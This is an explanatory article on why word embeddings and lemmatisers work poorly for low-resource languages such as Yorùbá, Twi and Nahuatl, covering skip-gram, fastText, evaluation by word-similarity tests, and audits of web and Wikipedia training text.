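# Unequal word embeddings and lemmatisers for low-resource languages as a fairness problem

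## What are word embeddings and lemmatisers, and why do they depend on how much text a language has?

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of usually a few hundred numbers that represents a word. A program calculates the numbers from the contexts the word appears in, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. A lemmatiser is a program that takes an inflected word, such as *mice* or *sang*, and returns its dictionary form, *mouse* or *sing*. Search engines, text classifiers and translation systems have long relied on both. Both work well for English but much worse, or not at all, for most of the world's several thousand languages. Much of this gap comes from how people build the tools.

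Word vectors are based on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and goes well over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach. A person can make that guess from two or three sentences, but the algorithms that learn word vectors need far more text.

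### How skip-gram learns a vector

The best-known way to get vectors out of plain text is skip-gram, part of the word2vec software that came out of Google in 2013. It trains a simple classifier on a task that nobody cares about for its own sake: given two words, estimate how likely one is to occur near the other. Good estimates require good vectors, and the vectors are what the engineer keeps. With the phrase "a tablespoon of apricot jam, a pinch", it goes like this:

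1. Every word in the vocabulary starts with two vectors of random numbers, *w* for its role as the target word and *c* for its role as a neighbour.
2. A window slides along the text. With *apricot* as the target and two words on either side, the real neighbours are *tablespoon*, *of*, *jam* and *a*.
3. For each real neighbour the program draws a few random words, say *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, to serve as false neighbours ("negative sampling").
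4. The estimated probability that a word is a real neighbour is σ(*c·w*). Here *c·w* is the dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results), and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) squeezes it between 0 and 1.
5. The program adjusts all the vectors involved by a small step that lowers the loss

$$L = -\left[\log \sigma(c_{real}\cdot w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-c_{false,i}\cdot w)\right]$$

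The vector for *apricot* moves slightly towards the vector for *jam* and slightly away from the one for *Tolstoy*. After enough steps, words that appear near the same words have similar vectors.

The method needs no human labels because the correct answers come from the text itself. This makes it attractive for a language without annotated data, but it also means that text is the only source of information. Training updates a word's target vector only when the word occurs. With this window, a word that occurs five times has twenty real neighbours per pass through the text, compared with 400,000 for a word that occurs 100,000 times. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) discarded every word with fewer than five occurrences, even with a billion words of news as training data. More text kept helping well beyond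 that size. On a test of analogies between phrases (Montreal is to the Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to what?), their best model got 66% right after training on 6 billion words and 72% after 33 billion.

### Measuring closeness

To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Jurafsky and Martin give counts, from Wikipedia, of how often certain words occur near *pie* and near *computer*. For *cherry* the counts are (442, 2), for *digital* (5, 1670) and for *information* (5, 3325). Then

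cos(*cherry*, *information*) = (442×5 + 2×3325) / (√(442² + 2²) × √(5² + 3325²)) = 8,860 / 1,469,667 ≈ 0.006

while the same sum for *digital* and *information* comes to more than 0.999. The vector for *information* is about twice as long as the one for *digital*, and the cosine ignores this, which is the point of dividing by the lengths: otherwise frequent words would look similar to everything. In a skip-gram vector no single dimension means anything as plain as "near *pie*", but the arithmetic is the same.

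### fastText and the problem of many forms

Skip-gram treats *hat* and *hats* as two unrelated strings. This is a small problem in English but a more serious one in Hungarian, where nouns have many more forms. *floret vectors*, a technical post from Explosion, the company behind the spaCy language software, counts 108 forms of *kalap* ("hat") with exactly two suffixes, one of six possessive endings and one of 18 case endings. Suppose a text mentions hats 400 times, spread evenly across the forms. Each of the two English forms would occur 200 times, but each of the 108 Hungarian forms would occur fewer than four times, which is below word2vec's frequency cut-off. The same amount of text therefore provides fewer examples of each word form in a language with rich inflection, as many low-resource languages have.

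fastText, a method from Facebook's AI laboratory, attacks this directly. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, split each word into overlapping character sequences, or n-grams, after marking its beginning and end. With sequences of three characters, *where* becomes `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`; in practice they used lengths from three to six. Each n-gram has a vector of its own, and so does the whole word. The software then averages them:

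$$v(word) = \frac{1}{|N|+1}\left(v_w + \sum_{n\in N} x_n\right)$$

where *N* is the set of the word's n-grams, *x_n* the vector of an n-gram and *v_w* the vector of the whole word. For a word that never occurred in training there is no *v_w*, and the average runs over the n-grams alone.

Published versions of the formula differ. Bojanowski and colleagues write a sum, as does *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (2018), the source of whatever vectors many smaller languages have. A blog post, *fasttext pretrained embeddings subword word representations* (2020), rebuilt the calculation and confirmed against the released English model that the code takes the average. For most purposes this makes no difference, because dividing a sum of vectors by a number changes its length but not its direction, so cosines stay the same. A variant in Mikolov, Grave and colleagues' *Advances in Pre-Training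 Distributed Word Representations* (2017) does matter, because it adds the whole-word vector to the mean of the n-gram vectors and so gives the whole word much more weight.

Rare forms benefit because every occurrence of any form of *kalap* trains the vectors of the pieces that the forms share, so a form with two occurrences, or none, still gets a usable vector. Bojanowski and colleagues found that accuracy on Czech analogies about grammar (such as *quick* : *quickly* :: *slow* : *slowly*) rose from 52.8% with skip-gram to 77.8%. Accuracy on analogies about meaning hardly changed, and in German it fell from 66.5% to 62.3%. Shared letters are better evidence about a word's ending than about its meaning. In Explosion's examples, which use a compact descendant of fastText, one of the nearest neighbours of *shrinkflation* is *Oblation*.

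The same paper has an encouraging result on small corpora. When trained on 1% of the English Wikipedia, fastText matched human judgements about rare words slightly better than word2vec's other algorithm trained on all of it (a correlation of 45 against 43, where 100 is perfect). But the experiment only simulated scarcity, using clean text in a standard spelling, and 1% of the English Wikipedia is still more text than the largest corpus available for some languages with over a million speakers.

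### Lemmas and lemmatisers

The other way to pool a word's forms is to replace them with their lemma before training. The lemma is the form that a dictionary lists, such as *mouse* for *mice* or *dormir* for Spanish *duermes* ("you sleep"). In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) lemmatised the whole English Wikipedia, about 2.5 billion words and other tokens, as a first step. This step is routine only for languages that have a decent lemmatiser.

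There are two main ways to build a lemmatiser. One is a finite-state transducer, a program of rules that linguists write by hand. It has states connected by arrows, and each arrow pairs a piece of the written word with a piece of its analysis. Following the arrows through Finnish *valossa* ("in the light") gives *valo*, noun, singular, inessive case. Following them in reverse turns that analysis back into *valossa*. The linguist has to supply a list of stems, the inflection class of each stem, and rules for the sound changes where stem and ending meet. This can take years and requires somebody who knows the grammar thoroughly, usually working with fluent speakers, but it needs hardly any running text. A stem missing from the list gets no analysis unless somebody has added a guessing component. An ambiguous form gets several analyses. For example, English *saw* is analysed as a form of both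 *see* and *saw*, and a separate step has to choose between them.

A trained lemmatiser learns from a treebank, a set of sentences in which people have marked the lemma, part of speech and grammatical relations of every word. It learns changes such as "replace final *-ies* with *-y*", and it can use the rest of the sentence to decide whether the lemma of *saw* is *see* or *saw*. It produces a lemma for any word, but the lemma may be wrong. Building a treebank requires texts, annotators with some grammatical training, guidelines they agree on and, preferably, a settled spelling.

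So the transducer needs expertise, while the trained model needs both expertise and text, and many languages are short of both. Adelani (2022), in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, lists basic tools that African languages lack, including dictionaries, morphological analysers (programs that split words into stems and endings), spell-checkers and even keyboards for typing the correct spelling. These shortages make each other worse. Without a suitable keyboard, people leave out letters or accents, and the misspelt text becomes training data.

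### Static, contextual and text-embedding models

word2vec, fastText and a third well-known method, GloVe, all produce static embeddings: one fixed vector per word, which a program looks up in a table. The verb *run* and the noun *run* share a vector, and so do all the senses of each. A contextual model, such as BERT, is a neural network that reads the whole sentence and computes a different vector for *run* each time. A text-embedding model produces one vector for a sentence or passage, mainly so that a search system can match questions with documents.

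Contextual models need much more raw text than static ones. The best text-embedding models also need people to write or label sentence triplets: a sentence, another close to it in meaning, and a third that looks similar but has a different meaning. Basoz, Horne and Opper (2026) point out in *Bootstrapping Embeddings for Low Resource Languages* that such data do not exist for many languages, including some with many millions of speakers.

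Static vectors have not disappeared. Xue and colleagues note that they remain in use where models must be small and fast. A recent case is the Russian text-embedding model that Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026) describe in *StaRSE*. It is a static table of word pieces, and it represents a sentence by averaging their vectors. It takes up 11.3 megabytes and handles a sentence in 0.08 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, against 1.43 for the contextual model closest to it in quality. The price is 2.6 points on a 100-point Russian benchmark relative to that model, and more relative to larger ones. An average also has no word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. (A lemmatiser had a part in this too: the developers used shared lemmas to filter the sentence pairs they trained on.)

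Russian developers can choose a static model for its speed, but those working on Nahuatl, an indigenous language of Mexico, have less choice. *Corpora Deduplication or Duplication in Natural Language Processing of Few Resourced Languages?* (Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a corpus of about 6.6 million words and cites earlier research estimating that contextual models need 10 to 100 million tokens. Mikolov and colleagues (2017) trained one set of English fastText vectors on 630 billion words of web text, nearly a hundred thousand times as much as the Nahuatl corpus. Static models can still learn something from the smaller corpus. *Two CFG Nahuatl for automatic corpora expansion* (2025) gives similar reasons for using them: they are quick to train from scratch and tolerate a corpus in which some words are rare.

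This argument has limits. Schneider, Gogolev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Subtokens*, agree that word2vec and fastText remain relevant for such languages, but warn that both still need substantial corpora. The argument also concerns models built from scratch on the language's own text. Adelani found that contextual models pretrained on many languages at once can help get around the shortage of text, even for African languages that were absent from the pretraining.

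### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, annotation or software, however many people speak it. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and Adelani observes that many have millions or tens of millions of speakers. Yet on a common scale from 0 to 5, which ranks languages by how much labelled and unlabelled data is available, every indigenous African language falls between 0 and 3, the low-resource range. He attributes this partly to colonial suppression, weak language policy since independence, and little government support.

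"Endangered" refers to whether children still learn a language, which is separate from whether the language is low-resource. Yorùbá is low-resource but not endangered. Northern Sámi is endangered but has had a good transducer for years because linguists in Norway and their collaborators wrote one. Latin has no native speakers but has several treebanks. Nahuatl has about 1.65 million speakers in Mexico, but they are spread over 29 recognised varieties with no standard spelling, and the tradition is mainly oral.

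A language can have some resources and lack others, so it may have a good version of one tool and a poor version of the other. Russian has plenty of raw text but, according to Malashenko and colleagues, few good labelled sentence pairs. Northern Sámi has the rules but lacks the text.

### Four routes to a gap

The most obvious cause of poor vectors is too little text, because most words then appear too rarely for training to produce stable vectors for them. Bad text is a separate problem, since even a large corpus can consist of web pages that are in the wrong language or missing their accents. Adelani traced the poor quality of the released fastText vectors for Yorùbá and Twi, a language of Ghana, to training text that was either scarce or poor, and retrained the vectors on carefully selected text to improve them.

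Lemmatisation errors cause problems even when the text itself is good. If the lemmatiser fails to connect *valossa* with *valo*, the evidence for that word stays split between the two forms. If it assigns a form to the wrong lemma, it mixes evidence for different words.

The last cause appears when engineers try to make up for missing text by borrowing vectors from a larger language. This relies on the two languages having matching words, which they often don't. Japanese, for example, has separate words for an elder brother (*ani*) and a younger one (*otōto*), while English uses *brother* for both, and more English text won't supply the distinction.

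## Which languages have word vectors, and how good are they?

Facebook's researchers released fastText vectors in two batches. The first covers 294 languages and was trained only on Wikipedia. The second covers 157 languages and was also trained on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of languages in the world as 7,000 to 8,000, so the first batch covers about 4% of them.

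Newer releases cover only slightly more languages. Wikilangs, a project that trains small language tools on Wikipedia text, covers more than 340. Its page for Scottish Gaelic, *Scottish Gaelic* (2026), lists word embeddings among its contents. In *Wikilangs*, the project's developer, omarkamali, has asked native speakers to help check how well the tools split up text, which suggests that nobody has yet checked this for many of the languages. None of these projects can cover a language without a Wikipedia edition, because they have no text to train on. Ga, the traditional language of Ghana's capital, has no edition, according to *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024).

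Contextual models usually cover fewer languages than static vectors do. In a Munich dissertation, Ye says they typically cover at most about 100 languages, and uses static vectors to extend them to languages they lack. Google's multilingual BERT, for example, includes Yorùbá but not Twi. This is one reason people still publish new static vectors, such as the *GrEmLIn* set for 87 low-resource languages (Gurgurov, Kumar and Ostermann, 2024).

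Most languages are in none of these collections. *Which Are the Low-Resource Languages of the Semantic Web?* (Mbengue, Monnin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the written languages in a standard linguistic database into six classes, based on how many Wikipedia articles and knowledge graph entries each language has. Knowledge graphs are databases of linked facts, such as Wikidata. The lowest class, known in the field as the "Left-Behinds", was by far the largest for every knowledge graph used.

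### Speakers and articles

One might expect the languages with vectors to be the ones with the most speakers. Bella and colleagues compared speakers, including second-language speakers, with Wikipedia articles as of February 2023. The last column here follows from their figures:

| Language | Speakers | Wikipedia articles | Speakers per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 300 million | 639,717 | 469 |
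| Bengali | 300 million | 134,966 | 2,223 |
| Marathi | 100 million | 90,421 | 1,106 |
| Breton | 200,000 | 78,361 | 2.6 |
| Swahili | 80 million | 76,417 | 1,047 |
| Hausa | 77 million | 21,190 | 3,634 |
| Pashto | 40 million | 17,202 | 2,325 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 50,000 | 15,859 | 3.2 |

Breton has slightly more articles than Swahili, with one four-hundredth of the speakers. Scottish Gaelic has nearly as many as Pashto, with one eight-hundredth. Bella and colleagues chose these pairs to make a point. Across languages in general, *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) gives a correlation of 0.52 between speakers and articles. Squaring that suggests that speaker numbers account for about a quarter of the variation in article numbers.

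Bella and colleagues point to money and institutions. Breton and Scottish Gaelic are in steep decline, but they are minority languages of rich countries and have the support of public funding and university departments. This can't fully explain the difference, since Swahili is an official language in several countries and also has academic support. Adelani adds a reason that fits the African cases better. Schools in much of Africa teach in English, French or Portuguese and often punish pupils for speaking indigenous languages, and many speakers of languages without national status never learn to write them. This leaves fewer people with the writing practice needed to contribute to an encyclopaedia in these languages.

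Bella and colleagues accept a language's Wikipedia article count as a decent estimate of how much digital text it has, citing earlier work that found the count closely tied to the language's general health online. Adelani thinks the count often misleads, because Wikipedia is a small part of the web. The Wikipedia text used to train multilingual BERT came to about 100 gigabytes, while a later model used 2.4 terabytes from Common Crawl. He prefers to grade languages by the size of their Common Crawl text, from class 5 (over 50 gigabytes) down to class 1 (as little as 5 megabytes, or just a Wikipedia edition). He adds that this works only if software has correctly identified the language of each page. It often fails to do so for small languages, such as Yorùbá.

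### How to test a set of vectors

A language can have word vectors that are close to useless. The usual check is a word-similarity test. The best known is WordSim-353, a list of 353 pairs of English words that people rated from 0 to 10 for how closely related they are. The tester calculates the cosine of each pair's vectors and checks whether the highly rated pairs also have high cosines.

A rating of 7 and a cosine of 0.5 are on different scales, so the tester compares only the order of the pairs. The measure for this is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. When there are no ties,

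$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here is an example with five pairs and invented numbers:

| Pair | Human rating | Rank | Cosine | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, nurse | 8.0 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| book, paper | 7.0 | 2 | 0.48 | 3 | 1 |
| money, bank | 6.5 | 3 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 |
| cup, water | 4.0 | 4 | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
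| king, cabbage | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, the reverse order gives −1, and random vectors average near 0. Random vectors would fairly often score high by luck with only five pairs, but about 95% of random sets would score within 0.1 of zero with 353 pairs.

### Yorùbá and Twi

In *Massive vs. Curated Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages*, Alabi, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2019) had native speakers translate WordSim-353 into two West African languages, Yorùbá and Twi, which made this test possible in both. Yorùbá has over 50 million speakers by their count, and Twi has about 9 million native speakers. Both languages had vectors in Facebook's releases, so they were nominally covered.

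The Twi file contained 935 words. When the team downloaded the whole Twi Wikipedia for their own use, it came to 5,820 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Word2vec usually ignores words that occur fewer than five times, so a text of that length can yield vectors for at most 1,164 words.

The larger Yorùbá file had about 150,000 words, but the team estimated that some 135,000 of them belonged to other languages, mostly English, French and Arabic. The estimate is rough because they ran a language detector on single words, without context, and the detector did not support Yorùbá. They counted a word as Yorùbá whenever the detector failed to name a language, so some real Yorùbá words that resemble words in other languages were probably counted as foreign. Even so, a Yorùbá speaker who looked through the file would have seen the problem in minutes.

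The scores were poor. The Wikipedia vectors reached a correlation of 0.14 in both languages, and the Yorùbá vectors from Wikipedia and Common Crawl together reached 0.07, which is hardly distinguishable from random numbers. For English, the corresponding figures are 0.67 and 0.78. Adding the web text thus gave English 11 points and gave Yorùbá nothing. (The two releases also differ in training method, so the text may not be the only cause.)

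The team then gathered text that native speakers had checked and trained new vectors on three collections of increasing size:

- The small clean collection had about 1.6 million tokens of Yorùbá, including the Bible, two novels and fully accented tweets. For Twi it was the Bible alone, about 735,000 tokens.
- The second collection added some noisy text: BBC news for Yorùbá, which brought the total to 2 million tokens, and the tiny Wikipedia for Twi, which made 742,000.
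- The third contained everything they could find, clean or noisy. Most of the additional text came from JW300, a corpus of Jehovah's Witnesses publications. Yorùbá now had roughly 13 million tokens and Twi 16 million.

They trained fastText on each, and also a second method, character-enhanced word embeddings (CWE), which other researchers had designed for Chinese. CWE averages a word's own vector with the mean of its characters' vectors. In the version the team used, each character has several vectors, depending on whether it stands at the beginning, middle or end of the word and on the context. The correlations were:

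| Training text | Yorùbá, fastText | Yorùbá, CWE | Twi, fastText | Twi, CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's release, Wikipedia | 0.136 | – | 0.143 | – |
| Facebook's release, Wikipedia and Common Crawl | 0.073 | – | – | – |
| Small, clean | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.354 | 0.377 |
| Small, clean plus some noisy | 0.302 | 0.345 | 0.388 | 0.437 |
| Large, clean and noisy | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.386 | 0.377 |

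The best scores, 0.39 for Yorùbá and 0.44 for Twi, are at least nearly three times those of the released vectors but still far below those for English. In the same study, a contextual model also did badly at finding names in Yorùbá news.

### What was wrong with the text

The main problem in Yorùbá is that much of the text online lacks some or all of its accents and dots. The language marks tone with accents on the vowels and distinguishes further sounds with dots under *e*, *o* and *s*. *Owó* is money, *òwò* is business, *ọwọ́* is a hand and *ọ̀wọ̀* is honour. Without the marks, all four become *owo*, whose vector is then an average of the contexts of all four words. When a corpus mixes marked and unmarked text, *owó* and *owo* count as different words, so the vocabulary grows and each form has fewer examples, while the unmarked forms remain ambiguous.

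Twi is also a tonal language, but its standard spelling doesn't mark tone, so even correctly written text can be ambiguous. *Papa* can mean "father" or "good", and Alabi and colleagues give a natural sentence that means either that the speaker's father is around or that the speaker is in a good mood. They tried CWE mainly because of this ambiguity. The Twi Wikipedia text also had avoidable noise. It mixed two dialects, Asante and Akuapem, which spell many words differently, especially at the end. It contained a good deal of English, and some of its sentences read as if learners of Twi had written them. Word vectors are learned from the words that appear near each other, so learners' text can distort them even when every word is real and correctly spelt.

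Dialect differences are also the most likely reason that more Twi text did not help. The 742,000-token collection is almost entirely one book, mainly in the Asante dialect. About 96% of the 16-million-token collection comes from Jehovah's Witnesses texts, which are mostly in the Akuapem dialect, with some mixing of dialects, spelling mistakes and accents that standard Twi does not use. Two spellings of a word divide its training examples between them, as two inflected forms do. If the test's translators used Asante spellings, much of the extra text also trained vectors for spellings that were not in the test.

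JW300 had the opposite effect in Yorùbá. The Yorùbá speakers rated the Yorùbá part of the corpus as very clean, with full accents, and fastText's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.39 with the large collection. The same corpus was therefore good for one language and noisy for the other, and people had to read it to find out which.

Alabi and colleagues conclude that 742,000 selected Twi tokens are "significantly better" than 16 million noisy ones, but their table supports a weaker claim. With fastText the two collections tie, with correlations of 0.388 and 0.386. Only CWE shows a gap, 0.437 against 0.377. The Twi test has 274 pairs, so the sampling error of each correlation is about 0.05. The error in the difference is probably somewhat smaller, since both sets of vectors were tested on the same pairs, but this is one result for one method. The table does clearly show that twenty times as much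 text brought no improvement, which is nearly as important for anyone deciding how to spend a small budget.

Their explanation of why the short Wikipedia text helped Twi is also doubtful. They write that it doubled the vocabulary and made the model less biased towards religious language. The fastText vocabulary did grow from 9,923 words to 18,494, but a text of 5,820 tokens cannot add 8,571 new words, so something else must have changed between the two runs, perhaps the frequency cut-off. In the CWE runs the vocabulary grew by a plausible 1,032 words, and the score still rose by 0.06.

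Whether a text is too noisy to use depends partly on the method. Adding the badly accented BBC text lowered the Yorùbá score slightly with fastText but raised it a lot with CWE, from 0.263 to 0.345. The team suggests that CWE's extra information about single characters becomes useful when accents are unreliable.

### How far the scores can be compared

The Yorùbá, Twi and English tests aren't quite equally hard, so 0.14 and 0.67 aren't strictly comparable. The translators started from English words, and 98 of the 446 had no single-word equivalent in Yorùbá. *Keyboard* became a phrase meaning "typing board" and *laboratory* became one meaning "research room", but a table of word vectors has no entries for phrases. Another 61 were transliterations, such as *dókítà* for *doctor*, and many of those will be rare in a corpus of Bibles and novels.

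For Twi, the team dropped the 79 pairs containing words that could only be translated as longer phrases, which left 274. This probably made the test easier, since it removed much of the vocabulary that Twi texts seldom use. Some English words share a Twi translation. *Money* and *currency* are both *sika*, and 32 other English words translate to only 14 Twi words. When both words in a pair have the same translation, the test compares a vector with itself, so the cosine is 1 however bad the vectors are. *Drink* has two translations, *nsa* for the noun and *nom* for the verb, so the translators had to choose between them.

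The ratings also come mostly from English speakers. Alabi and colleagues changed a rating only where it was plainly wrong for the language, as with *soap* and *opera*, which have no connection in Twi. They rely on earlier work which found that similarity judgements agree well across languages, with a correlation of 0.86 between English and Spanish scores. But Spanish is much more closely related to English than Yorùbá is. Vectors that matched Yorùbá speakers' judgements perfectly would still lose some points on a test with English ratings.

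The paper labels the English figures as Pearson correlations, which use the raw numbers instead of the ranks, while the Yorùbá and Twi figures are Spearman correlations. This may be a mistake. Even if it isn't, the two measures usually differ by only a few points on this sort of data, far less than the gap of 50 or more points between English and Yorùbá.

These faults hardly affect the comparison between the released vectors and the new ones, which were scored on the same Yorùbá and Twi tests, so the improvement from 0.14 to about 0.4 is real. They matter more for comparisons between languages. The gap with English is certainly large, but it shouldn't be quoted to two decimal places, and there is no good reason to say that Twi, at 0.44, has better vectors than Yorùbá, at 0.39.

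### Auditing text from the web

Two languages are a small sample, and researchers are more likely to study a language they speak if its vectors have frustrated them. Two audits have examined the training text of many more languages.

For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to read samples from five widely used multilingual datasets. The volunteers marked up to 100 lines for each language in each dataset as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all (menus, part numbers, broken characters). In the three datasets of sentence pairs, they also marked wrong translations. In 87 of the 205 samples, fewer than half the lines were usable, and in 15 none were. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest languages, so these proportions do not describe the datasets as a whole.

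In mC4, a large collection of web text, much of the "Hawaiian" is Twi, a Ghanaian language. The language identifier for mC4 did not cover Twi, so it assigned Twi pages to the most similar-looking language it did cover. Twi speakers thus lost text that existed online, and a Hawaiian model trained on mC4 would have learned partly from Twi.

Such errors went unnoticed for years, partly because most of the sentences in mC4 are in English, Russian and a few other large languages whose text is almost perfect. An engineer who spot-checks the dataset at random will see mostly those languages. They also raise the share of correct lines from 72%, when every language counts equally, to 93%, when every sentence counts equally.

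For Yorùbá the results look better than the fastText vectors would lead one to expect:

| Dataset | Yorùbá lines in the dataset | Correct lines in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 46,214 | 85% |
| OSCAR | 64 | 98% |
| CCAligned (English–Yorùbá pairs) | 175,192 | 35% |

OSCAR's developers identified languages in the same way as Facebook's team did for the 157-language vectors. Their Yorùbá text was almost all Yorùbá, but there were only 64 lines of it. CCAligned's 35% depends partly on translation quality. In another 35% of the pairs, both languages were right but the translation was wrong, and that Yorùbá may still be usable for training word vectors. However, the standard for "correct" was generous. Kreutzer and colleagues wanted an upper bound on quality and told the volunteers to be forgiving, and the scheme had no category for missing accents, so a page of Yorùbá without a single tone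 mark could pass. mC4's Yorùbá could therefore be poor training text for vectors even though 85% of it was rated correct.

In the same audit, Kreutzer and colleagues compared the training data for 21 languages with the scores of a multilingual translation model. The comparison gives some evidence on whether amount or quality matters more, though for translation rather than word vectors. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which is an estimate of the number of correct sentences. This agrees with the Yorùbá result, where more text helped when most of it was clean.

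### Auditing Wikipedia

In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) tested whether Wikipedia is the clean alternative to web crawls that many developers take it to be. They ran all the non-English editions, more than 340, through three filters normally used on messy web pages. The filters removed characters in the wrong script, then exact duplicate articles, then near-duplicates. In total, they removed 29% of all articles and 12% of all text.

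Nearly all of the removed articles were near-duplicates, mostly written by bots that fill in a template thousands of times. The Cebuano edition, in a language of the Philippines, had 6.1 million articles, more than almost any other edition. By an earlier estimate, bots wrote 99% of them, and the filter for near-duplicates removed 80%. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles to the filter for identical text alone, and many of these contained only one word, the heading for a list of references. The article counts earlier in this section are therefore upper limits, and some languages have far less real content than their counts suggest.

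Tatariya and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia editions into four quality tiers by how much text survived. The Yorùbá and Twi editions were in the lower two, but 113 editions in the lowest-resource classes made the top tier, while Swedish and Vietnamese, with over a million articles each, were in the third. A few dedicated moderators may explain a small edition's high rank. Small editions therefore don't necessarily have poor text, and the text in the Yorùbá and Twi editions is probably worse than in the typical small Wikipedia.

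The team also checked that the filters were removing the right text. They trained small contextual models for 50 languages, once on the full edition and once on the filtered one, and tested them on sorting texts by topic. For most languages the difference was under five points, so the deleted text had contributed little. Models trained on a random selection of articles of the same size as the filtered edition did worse on average. Filtering raised the score for Cebuano by 12 points but lowered it by 12 for Acehnese, an Indonesian language. The Acehnese edition had only 13,000 articles, and the filters removed more than half of them. When text is that scarce, repetitive text can be better than none for a model trained from scratch. When the team instead adapted an existing multilingual model to Acehnese, training on the filtered text scored 8 points higher.

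These filters detect only problems that a program can identify without knowing the language. They do not detect missing accents, mixed dialects or sentences written by learners. In an edition that uses the Latin alphabet, they also miss whole paragraphs of English. An edition in the top tier has varied text in the right script, but a native speaker may not consider it well written.

### Machine-translated articles

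Machine translation has made this blind spot more important. Wikipedia has a tool that helps editors create articles by translating them from other editions, and it has been on by default in the Dagbani edition since 2024. Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, now has 14,505 articles, three times as many as Twi with 4,736, although researchers have paid far more attention to Twi. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* attributes the high count largely to the tool. The Twi count includes material from the separate Akan edition, which closed in 2023. Vectors trained on the Twi edition today would cover far more than 935 words, but some of that growth comes from the added Akan material.

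Translation tools do harm when nobody corrects their output, which is often the case. In 2025, volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. For Inuktitut, an indigenous language of Canada, one estimate found machine-translated passages in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences. Both estimates are rough, and neither comes with a test of word vectors trained on the text. Such vectors would reflect how words are used in the English original, along with the translation system's errors. Translation systems for small languages are trained partly on Wikipedia, so an error in one article can contribute to errors in later ones.

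## What goes wrong when a language has a poor lemmatiser?

Suppose a noun appears 40 times in a small corpus, twice in each of 20 inflected forms. If the training program has a minimum count of three, it discards all 20 forms and the noun gets no vector. If a lemmatiser first replaces every form with the lemma, the program finds 40 occurrences of one word and, with a window of two words on either side, has 160 neighbouring words to learn from. A lemmatiser that recognised only half the forms would give the program 20 occurrences of the lemma, which is enough for a vector, though a poorer one.

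This splitting happens in large languages too. *Resource-Size matters* (Ahmed and Mehler, 2018) describes how the evidence for *klein* ("small") in German is spread over *kleine*, *kleines*, *kleinem* and other forms. But German has enough text that most of those forms still get a decent vector.

A poor lemmatiser can also merge different words. Bergmanis and Goldwater (2019), in *Training Data Augmentation for Context-Sensitive Neural Lemmatization*, give the example of the Latvian nouns *ceļš* ("road") and *celis* ("knee"), which share all their plural forms and the genitive singular. Suppose a corpus mentions roads 300 times and knees 100 times, and 60 of the mentions of knees use shared forms. If the lemmatiser always chooses "road" for a shared form, the vector for *ceļš* will be trained on 360 contexts, one in six of them about knees, and the vector for *celis* on only 40. Without a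 lemmatiser, the shared forms would be just as ambiguous, but the forms that belong only to "road" would have vectors trained only on contexts about roads. With this lemmatiser, all forms of "road" share one vector that is partly about knees. Some forms could belong to more than two words. The Turkish word *dolar* can be a form of "dollar", "wrap", "fill" or the musical note C, according to Liu (2021), in *Computational Morphology with Neural Network Approaches*.

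Dictionary lookup also suffers, because a program that can't get from *sang* to *sing* finds no entry. The translation system in *CUNI systems for WMT21* (2021) had to use approved terms from a database. Its developers lemmatised both the database and the input sentences so that a term would match its entry whatever its ending. Their lemmatiser normally uses context, but they gave it one word at a time on both sides to keep the results consistent. For this purpose, a lemma can be wrong as long as every form of the word gets the same one.

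### Rules or training data?

*LemmaGen* (Jursic, Mozetic and colleagues, 2010) argues for trained lemmatisers because they can handle unknown words and because training data is easier and cheaper to get than rules. Its example is a researcher who obtains ready-made lexicons from one of two large distributors of language data. This is a good argument for the languages in the distributors' catalogues, but for other languages somebody has to produce the data first. Bergmanis and Goldwater mention a Bengali corpus of 20,000 words, annotated only with lemmas, that took about two person-months. This is much less work than building a full transducer, and it could be done for many languages if there were people to do it.

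In practice, whether a language has a trained lemmatiser depends on whether it has a treebank. *Universal Lemmatizer* (2019) came with models for 52 languages. Stanford NLP's *Model Performance* page lists scores for the widely used Stanza software by treebank, so a language without a treebank doesn't appear.

Developers can also notice failures more easily in a lemmatiser built as a transducer than in a trained model. Anyone can count the words that a transducer leaves without an analysis, but only someone who knows the language can tell how many of a trained model's lemmas are wrong.

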